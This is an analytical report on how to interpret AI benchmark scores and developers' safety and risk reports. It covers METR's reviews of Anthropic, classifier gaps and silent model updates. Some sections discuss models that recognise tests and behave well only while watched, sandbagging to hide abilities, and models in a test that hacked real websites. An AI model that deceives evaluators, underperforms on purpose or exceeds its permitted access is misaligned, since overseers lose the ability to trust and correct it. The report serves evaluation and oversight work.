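| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert-level questions) | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| OSWorld 2 (operating a computer) | 72.6% | 72.9% |

Chance could explain the tiny gap on OSWorld 2, but not plausibly the gap of nearly eight points on Humanity's Last Exam, which has about 2,500 questions. One model does seem to be better at some things and worse at others.

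Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the reverse pattern, so no single ranking of these tasks by difficulty fits both people and models.

Statisticians can give each model several abilities and let each benchmark weight them differently. The formula then becomes

expected score = logistic(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … − d)

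where each a is one of the model's abilities, each w is the weight that the benchmark gives to that ability, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. Researchers who fitted four abilities to data from 2026 got axes that roughly matched abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent work and older question-answering tests. This version predicted held-out scores better than a single number did. But it has far more unknowns to estimate from the same sparse scores, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added assumptions, such as that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. The axis for older tests is close to useless for current models, because hardly anyone has run those tests on them.

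Epoch AI publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general index. A model with a general index of 155 and a maths index of 160 does as well on maths tests as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160. For someone choosing a model for a particular job, the index for that field is usually a better guide than the general one, although it may rest on only two benchmarks.

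### Selected scores and unequal settings

The index is only as accurate as the scores it uses, and developers choose which of their own scores to publish. Suppose that a model's result on each test differs from its overall capability by about five index points, up or down at random. A developer that runs ten tests and publishes the best four will overstate the model's capability by about 4.5 points on average, which is equivalent to nearly doubling its METR time horizon. To reduce this bias, Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable to the developer.

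An accurate score can also mislead when the comparison is unfair. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, July 2024) gives examples from several companies. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but it had let the model reason step by step and compared the result with rivals' scores obtained without that help. Under the rivals' method, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the original GPT-4 from a year earlier, although the version of GPT-4 on sale at the time did better than Opus on more than half of the tests run on both. Chan found that specific claims about scores were almost always correct, and advised readers to check which tests, rivals and settings the claims were based on.

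Similar problems persisted in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI figures that put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that involved a fallback model. If Fable averaged 50% on the 113, including the other nine could move its overall score by up to 3.7 points either way. The exclusion could therefore account for at most about two thirds of Astra's lead.

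The two models also ran at different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how long a model works on a problem. These settings can change which model ranks first. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* points out that Fable 5.2 leads a separate index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis at maximum effort but ties with its rivals at the next setting down. The maximum setting costs much more, so a buyer may never use the version that earned the top score.

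### Leaked questions and gamed leaderboards

Benchmark questions and answers often end up on the internet, and from there in training data. A model may then recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with more than a thousand new problems, written to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular test of school maths. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models showed little sign of memorization.

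A leak distorts the index less when the model has more scores. Suppose that leaked questions raise a score from 60% to 80% on a test with a slope of 0.1. Judged on that test alone, the model would look 9.8 points more capable. If the model has scores on four similar tests, including the leaked one, its index rises by roughly 2.5 points. If it has scores on 20, the index rises by about half a point. New models tend to have the fewest scores, so the index is least reliable for the models people are most curious about.

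Developers can also train a model for a particular benchmark without seeing its questions, for example by training it heavily on similar ones. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models lag behind closed ones.

Leaderboards based on votes have a different weakness. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, luck would put the highest score about two standard errors above the true rating. The Epoch index excludes such leaderboards because it needs scores between 0 and 1.

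### An audit of the public record

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined whether public data could support forecasts of AI progress. The audit covers 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. Costa had hoped to relate training compute to METR's time horizon but found both figures for only seven systems. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but METR had measured none of them. METR had measured 26 of the 27 closed systems, but 19 of the 27 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026.

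Forecasters can't safely assume these gaps are random. Closed developers stopped disclosing the information needed to estimate compute as their models became more commercially important, so the seven systems with both figures mostly date from an earlier period.

METR revised its set of tasks, and Costa also compared the seven systems that had results from both versions. A doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one (95% interval 2.0 to 2.6). Joining the two series would therefore make progress appear to speed up when only the test had changed.

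Six systems had taken both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, which allows a second comparison to test the index's formula. The two tests appeared to differ only in difficulty on the logistic scale that the index uses, but on plain percentages they also differed in how fast scores rose. This mildly supports the logistic curve, though six systems are too few to reveal a difference in slope smaller than about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 shared systems.

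Of the audit's 71 quantitative findings, 52 (73%) came from METR, so any consistent bias in METR's tasks or scoring would affect most of the record. This share partly reflects how Costa built the sample. METR publishes two time horizons per system, one for 50% success and one for 80%, so the 26 systems account for all 52 findings. Costa stresses that the percentages describe this record, not all published evaluations. The Epoch index draws on dozens of benchmarks, so it depends much less on any one tester.

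### Benchmark scores and real work

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. According to the summary on its *Publications* page, none of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. The index ranks models against one another, so the top model may still not be good enough for a particular job.

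One possible reason is that a benchmark question usually makes clear what counts as a good answer, while an employer often leaves the worker to figure that out. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a related weakness in Astra, which can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants.

However, Epoch AI's result comes from one organisation's tasks, and the models might do better at other kinds of work. "Real work" covers many skills, and a test of it, like any other test, may measure only a few of them.

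High benchmark scores can also mislead readers about how much work a model can do without help. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test first came out. The newer models also had better software around them, so the increase isn't due to the models alone.

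### From general to dangerous capability

Safety assessors often need to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Fewer public test results are available for these abilities than for maths or coding, so assessors may be tempted to infer them from the model's general capability.

Some evidence supports estimating a model's dangerous capabilities from its general benchmark scores. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared models' general capability with their results on many safety benchmarks, including WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. More capable models generally scored higher on WMDP. This makes sense because much of the knowledge needed to grow a dangerous virus is ordinary microbiology, and a model that can find and fix bugs has many of the skills needed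 to exploit them.

The correlation may not hold for the next model, though. Scores on different tests may rise together because skills carry over from one subject to another, or because developers work on many subjects at once. If the second explanation is important, a developer can deliberately weaken the correlation. For example, it could remove papers on dangerous viruses from the training data, producing a model that has a high general index but performs poorly on questions about them. Conversely, Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models may get a low index despite being very capable in their own field, so a low score would offer little reassurance about a model built to design proteins.

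Costa similarly argues that measures of safety can matter for decisions even if they don't rise steadily with general capability. For example, whether a model refuses dangerous requests depends on training choices as well as ability.

Direct tests are better evidence where they exist. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index includes many benchmarks that the general index leaves out, and a model can have a cybersecurity value even with too few scores for a general one. No equivalent index exists for biological weapons. Any of these scores will be too low if the testers fail to bring out the model's full ability or if the model detects the test and underperforms.

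Even a direct test can leave readers with the wrong conclusion. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack, dividing the task into five stages, from coming up with an idea to releasing the agent. With access to GPT-4, experts did better at all five stages and students at three. OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect, because it treated the stages as five separate questions and set a stricter standard for each. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task and that the combined improvement was significant.

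It is also hard to say how high a score has to be before a model is dangerous. Even a low score can matter, because an attacker can keep trying. For example, the index predicted that model A would score 14% on test Q, a test of breaking into computer systems. If each attempt had an independent 14% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a model may succeed every time on a few easy targets and never on the rest, in which case more attempts would add nothing. The average score is the same in both cases, so an outsider would need the results for individual tasks to tell them apart.

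## Reading developers' safety reports as evidence of risk

Benchmark scores give some idea of what a model can do, but its risk also depends on who might misuse it, whether it might cause harm unprompted, and what would prevent either. Developers address these questions in their system cards and risk reports. A system card usually includes general benchmarks and tests of the model's dangerous knowledge and skills, how often it refuses harmful requests, and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intended. A risk report covers a developer's most important models at a given date and argues for a conclusion about how likely they are to contribute to a catastrophe.

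Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026. For each danger, it described how the harm could happen, which models were relevant, what they could do and what safeguards existed, and then gave an overall rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a more elaborate argument. Its section on misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) makes eight numbered claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to do harm without leaving signs of it. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, by Anthropic's own account, many of the other claims would fail if this one did, so it is a sensible place to start for readers who don't have time for all 186 pages.

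### From test result to conclusion

A reader has to follow five steps to get from a test to a judgement about risk. The developer reports a test result, infers what the model could do outside the test, describes a threat that this ability would worsen, lists the safeguards against that threat, and reaches a conclusion about the remaining risk. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a set of questions about growing viruses. The score matters little if attackers mainly lack laboratory skills rather than textbook knowledge, or if filters reliably block such questions.

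In 2025 Google DeepMind concluded that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have dangerous capabilities in biology and related fields. The company's reason was that the model could not yet help someone consistently or completely through the hardest stages of making a weapon. Readers could follow only parts of the chain:

| Link | What Google DeepMind published | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | Sample questions and full details of how testers prompted the model |
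| Capability | A comparison with earlier Gemini models | A comparison with human experts |
| Threat | A reference to the hardest stages of making a weapon | How the scores relate to those stages |
| Safeguard | Little that the argument needed, since it relied on the model's inability | Reasons to expect low risk if the model were more able than the company thought |
| Conclusion | The model is not dangerous in this area | Any result that would have changed the conclusion |

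Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added the missing comparison with experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, which favors the model in that comparison.

Google DeepMind could still be right, because a model that beats experts on a written test may be unable to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. But while a low score would have been good evidence that the model lacked something an attacker needs, a score at expert level can't rule out danger, so the conclusion had to depend on other evidence. Google DeepMind mentioned open-ended red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but published no results from it.

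Anthropic made a different kind of argument about Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the model's assessment, Anthropic thought the model could probably give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make known chemical or biological weapons. It still considered the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible", citing classifiers that screen conversations in real time, controls on who is exempt from them, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. This argument depends on whether the safeguards work and cover everyone with access. Outsiders can test the classifiers on the public product, but they can't see who gets access to the model in other ways.

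In the August report, Anthropic divides each misalignment risk into three factors:

expected harm = chance that the problem occurs × harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The blogger thezvi accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure the factors. Errors in them also multiply, so if each of the three factors is estimated at a third of its true value, the estimated risk will be 1/27 of the true risk. Anthropic states its main claims in words such as "unlikely" and "low", so readers can't easily see how much a mistake in one claim would change the result.

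### What developers leave out

Reed and colleagues checked three spring 2025 reports, OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. STREAM lists 28 pieces of information that outside experts need, such as the number of questions, the exact model version and the scores of human experts. Some items are alternatives, so no more than 23 apply to any one test. For most tests, two analysts independently marked each item as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three authors then resolved the disagreements and invited the companies to comment.

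Even with partial credit, OpenAI's report covered 11 of 20 applicable items for one test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's report covered at most 11 of 23 items for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. Together, the three reports at least partly covered 16 of the 23 items, so the developers could improve a good deal by copying one another. No report contained a sample question, a full account of how testers prompted the model, or a concrete statement of what result would have changed the conclusion.

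These companies were among the most open at the time, so including their rivals would probably have made the results look worse. But the standard came out after the three reports, and its lead author, McCaslin, was also one of the analysts. The marks also measure only how well a developer described a test, so a badly designed test could get full marks.

A test's format can change what its results mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments in which the model picks a single answer, which suggested no progress. After OpenAI's report came out, SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, published a recommendation to use a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version may have been unable to separate the two models. OpenAI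 had disclosed the format it used, but not how it might affect the comparison.

A missing threshold is harder for readers to work around. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but it didn't say what test result would show that they had reached that point. It also ruled out dangerous hacking abilities because its models did not do well enough on professional-level challenges, though Deep Research, its research agent, had solved 70% of them. OpenAI didn't say what score would have been high enough, so readers can't judge whether 70% was too low to be dangerous.

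Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, studied a wider range of documents and rated how well they supported 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment, using a three-point scale. Of these, 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% had no support, and the rest were in between. Claims about safety had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsupported.

The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model, and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project, so the percentages don't describe the leading developers' system cards. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims, which is almost exactly what one would get by treating all 412 claims as independent. But the claims came from only 92 documents, and a careless author probably leaves several unsupported, so the true uncertainty is likely to be larger. The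 study measured whether readers could verify the claims. An unsupported claim may still be true, so the results don't show how often developers are wrong.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. They may give it tools, rewrite the instructions, let it try several times or fix trivial problems such as a wrongly formatted answer. Users do these things too, and some will spend far longer on them than the testers did. A low score can therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out.

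The difference can be very large. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, success on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. On part of a similar test, Anthropic measured Claude 3.6 Sonnet at 0.21, while METR had earlier measured it at 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but the gap of 0.30 was ten times the improvement Anthropic measured in its next model.

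Weak elicitation mostly makes models look less capable than they are. A high score is still good evidence that a model can do something, while a low score only sets a minimum. Readers could allow for this if they knew roughly how much effort the testers had made, but that is one of the items that no report in the STREAM comparison covered fully. (Whether the tested version is the one that users get is a separate problem.)

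More effort to draw out a model's abilities would not always change the conclusion about its risk. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers thought that someone might get Claude Opus 4 to do hour-long programming tasks reliably with very expensive methods, such as taking a vote among 1,000 attempts. They did not think this would make the model much more dangerous, because the methods would be impractical and the resulting ability would still be far below what serious sabotage requires.

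### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. This mainly makes alignment tests less reliable, because in these tests testers watch what a model chooses to do. A model with dangerous tendencies that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

Suppose a reader thinks a new model has a 10% chance of having dangerous tendencies. Harmless models pass an alignment test 95% of the time and dangerous ones 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 2%. Now suppose instead that dangerous models often recognise the test and therefore pass 80% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance only to about 9%, so it is very weak evidence that the model is safe.

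Anthropic argues in its August report that when a model recognises a test, this only partly undermines the alignment assessment. The blogger thezvi objects that recognition undermines the assessment most if the model really is dangerously misaligned, as in the example. An aligned model will behave much the same whether or not it recognises the test.

A model could also deliberately underperform on tests of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic argued in 2025 that pretending to be weak would seldom help a misaligned model, since people give more work and freedom to models that seem capable. METR disagreed because it thought such a model might hide its abilities to avoid detection, or to mislead researchers about the pace of progress while it waited for a better opportunity. METR also wanted more detail on Anthropic's argument that training for reliability would make sandbagging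 difficult. If that training had used only short tasks, a model might still be able to underperform on long ones.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has several times let METR check a risk report against nonpublic information. These reviews are among the few checks on developers' safety arguments that use such information. The table summarizes four of them.

| Date | Subject | METR's view of the report | METR's view of the risk |
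|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Evidence mostly clear, some reasoning overconfident | Low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Several supporting claims weak | Very low but not negligible |
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Evidence inadequate for the conclusion | Very low, in light of later evidence |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Public version understated how much progress had sped up | Low, but an early-warning threshold may have been crossed |

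For its October 2025 review, METR read the full text of Anthropic's report, a critical review by an internal team and samples of test data. It also interviewed key employees and asked whether any staff had blown the whistle on the report. METR rated 16 claims, agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. It mainly objected that Opus 4 could in theory reason towards bad ends "instinctively", without writing anything down that a tester would notice. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in the meantime, so the review improved the published report.

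In March 2026 METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, this time about Opus 4.6. It had read five passages missing from the public version of the report. Its main worry was that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened the alignment assessment. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Despite its inside access, METR relied partly on public evidence, saying it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

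The May 2026 review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in February that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the possible answers were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

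Small surveys can't rule out much. If none of 15 randomly chosen employees thinks a model could replace a junior researcher, up to about 18% of the staff could still think so (at 95% confidence). Employees who work most closely with the model may also know things their colleagues don't.

METR also objected to the structure of the argument, because Anthropic had concentrated on the full automation of research, while AI could dangerously accelerate research well before it replaced researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which takes account of changes Anthropic planned to make, repeats this criticism and the one about the survey. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had had only the original report. It accepted the low rating because of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.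 Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but readers could not have known that from its published argument.

### What the August report understated

By November 2026 the argument about speeding up research had become more important. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

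The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but did not show how close that estimate was to two. A reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" might reasonably imagine 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

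METR reached these conclusions during a larger investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of the material, which included test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

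The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about how hard the tests are gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also rather slow before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

Outsiders would have had trouble finding even the central estimate. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and not a lasting change of pace. Scores from newer internal models made that explanation less plausible and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. If the best models stay inside the company, estimates based only on public releases will lag behind.

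How much an inside check should count also depends on the terms under which it was done. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's publication process. But a veto can create selection bias, since the public may see only the reviews that a company is willing to have published. In the investigation of research speed, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

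METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers, but it accepts free use of their models and needs their cooperation for internal access. It published the critical reviews of May and November, which is some evidence that this dependence has not kept it from criticizing them. The four reviews in the table all concern one company, which invited them, and a developer that invites scrutiny may well write more careful reports than one that avoids it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside companies, also included Google, Meta and OpenAI.

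### Eleven months without filters

A developer can also mislead readers by being mistaken about its own system. In May 2025 Anthropic began using classifiers to block conversations that might help someone make a biological weapon, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the August report, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors couldn't have screened out even someone with basic skills who wanted to make a known weapon.

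The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer received a record of the conversations the filters should have caught. Anthropic's February report rated the risk from its models as "very low", but Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms when it wrote the report. It now says the rating should have been "low".

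A small gap can outweigh the weaknesses of the filter itself. If u is the share of dangerous requests that arrive by an unfiltered route and m is the share that the filter misses elsewhere, then

share that gets through = u + (1 − u)m

If a filter misses 1% of the dangerous requests it checks, and 2% of all dangerous requests bypass it, about 3% get through, three times the rate measured in the filter's tests. This calculation assumes that attackers choose a route at random. The filter would not have stopped an attacker who knew about the gap and got a job with a vendor. Anthropic thinks a vendor could probably have hired a malicious person before April 2026.

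After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

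This is fairly good evidence that nobody openly asked for help with a weapon. It is weaker evidence that nobody spread innocent-looking questions over many conversations, because staff read only what the model had flagged. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk in practice, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other problems of this kind exist undetected.

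A related failure came to light in April 2026, when an outsider told Anthropic that several contractors had obtained a key giving them unauthorized access to models. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers, even though Anthropic's case for that model had listed controls on classifier exemptions among its safeguards. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the unauthorized access route had been open for several weeks. The blogger thezvi adds a third example, a test in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests.

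An outsider reading the February report could not have found the gap, since Anthropic did not know about it. METR's May review, which dealt with the section on automated research, would not have found it either. Readers can still allow for unknown flaws when they estimate risk. Suppose a developer puts the yearly risk of some disaster at 1 in 10,000. A reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the developer's argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1 in 200 if it does. The reader's overall estimate should then be about 1 in 2,900. Most of that comes from the possibility that the developer is wrong, so even if the developer's own figure fell to zero, the estimate would still be about 1 in 4,000.

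In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity tests and its own uncertainty as reasons for the change.

Anthropic also had an instance of its model Mythos 5 review the draft of this section, with access to internal messages, documents and code. After a 24-minute review, the model described the draft as candid and largely faithful. But it called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident. The model acknowledged that it was hardly an independent reviewer of its own developer's assessment of such models, so its criticisms are stronger evidence than its praise. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair.

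### The case for redaction and brevity

Developers have serious reasons to withhold some of this evidence. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it redacted text that would help people misuse the model or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. For example, a detailed account of which biology questions a model answers well could help an attacker decide where to start.

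METR compared the full and redacted versions of the October 2025 report and thought Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. The redactions were small and clearly marked. The only ones that mattered to METR's conclusions concerned how much more compute had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared this information with the reviewers.

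The redactions of November 2026 were far more extensive. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what had sped up the research would show other developers how to do the same, and so increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

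This argument is stronger than commercial secrecy alone, but it also suits a company that wants to stay ahead of its rivals, and outsiders can't judge how useful the missing details would be to those rivals. METR recorded Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Some compromises preserve much of the value of disclosure. Under the STREAM standard, a developer that withholds a sensitive detail still gets credit if a third party attests to it. Publishing all the questions can ruin a private test, but Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example would give readers a good idea of the test while doing little harm. Developers could also black out parts of the example, as OpenAI has done.

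Long reports also have drawbacks. Developers often test models under severe time pressure before a release, and few people will read 186 pages to find the one claim that bears on their decision. A short report may therefore serve most readers better, as long as it keeps the details needed to interpret the results. Many of the STREAM items, such as the number of questions, the model version and the score that would have changed the developer's mind, take no more than a sentence each.

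## Whether published tests describe the system in use

A system card describes the system that a developer tested before release. The product can change a week later and keep its name, in which case the published results may no longer apply.

Developers retrain a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) to fix a fault, or replace the model with a smaller one distilled from it. They also quantize models, which means storing the weights with fewer digits. This makes a model cheaper to run but slightly changes its behavior. Many other changes don't affect the weights, such as rewriting the system prompt, loosening a filter, sending more questions to a cheaper model or cutting the time the system spends on each problem.

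Developers do not intend every change to their systems. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which X users got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. In the same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse for weeks before the company found them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

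*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get, without a disclosure that ties it to a named version and a date. Even when a developer does disclose changes, a model can change a lot while its name stays the same. DeepSeek has sold access to a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024, and its release notes list ten versions under that name over nineteen months. A company that tested deepseek-chat once and never read the notes would have been relying on results for a model it no longer used.

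The same model can also behave differently depending on who runs it. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not apply. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku directly in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days.

### From the test to the product

A published test applies to a product only if the report names a snapshot, one fixed version of the model. Outsiders must still be able to call that snapshot through the developer's API, the interface other software uses to send requests to the model. The report must also describe the method well enough for someone else to repeat the test. Abraham and Bucknall call this a chain of custody.

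OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names of product lines. The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't state which of them was tested, so readers can't tell whether the scores describe the version in use.

Anthropic's published tests come closer to describing the system in use. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some of the scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Those scores probably overstate what the public product will do, which is safer than understating it.

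Even if an evaluation report includes the name of the model snapshot tested, an outsider can't check that an API is running the same weights, system prompt and filters. The API's reply usually includes a model name, but the company running the API supplies that name.

### The Silent Updates scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers that sell access to their own models on 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations. The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI got the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Cohere got 22 points, but its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it.

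| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A changelog that covers changes in a model's behaviour | 3 of 9 |
| Terms of service that allow outside benchmarking | 3 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each general name points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a callable snapshot | 1 of 9 |
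| A usage policy tied to a specific version | 0 of 9 |
| A way to link an API response to the evaluation of that snapshot | 0 of 9 |

Most of these developers publish serious safety tests. The main problem is that outsiders cannot connect the results to the product. The connection is even weaker for chatbots, because none of the seven developers that run one discloses which model snapshot it uses.

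Outsiders could rerun the tests, but six of the nine developers have terms that may forbid it. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking, while the other five have broader clauses about competing products. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports.

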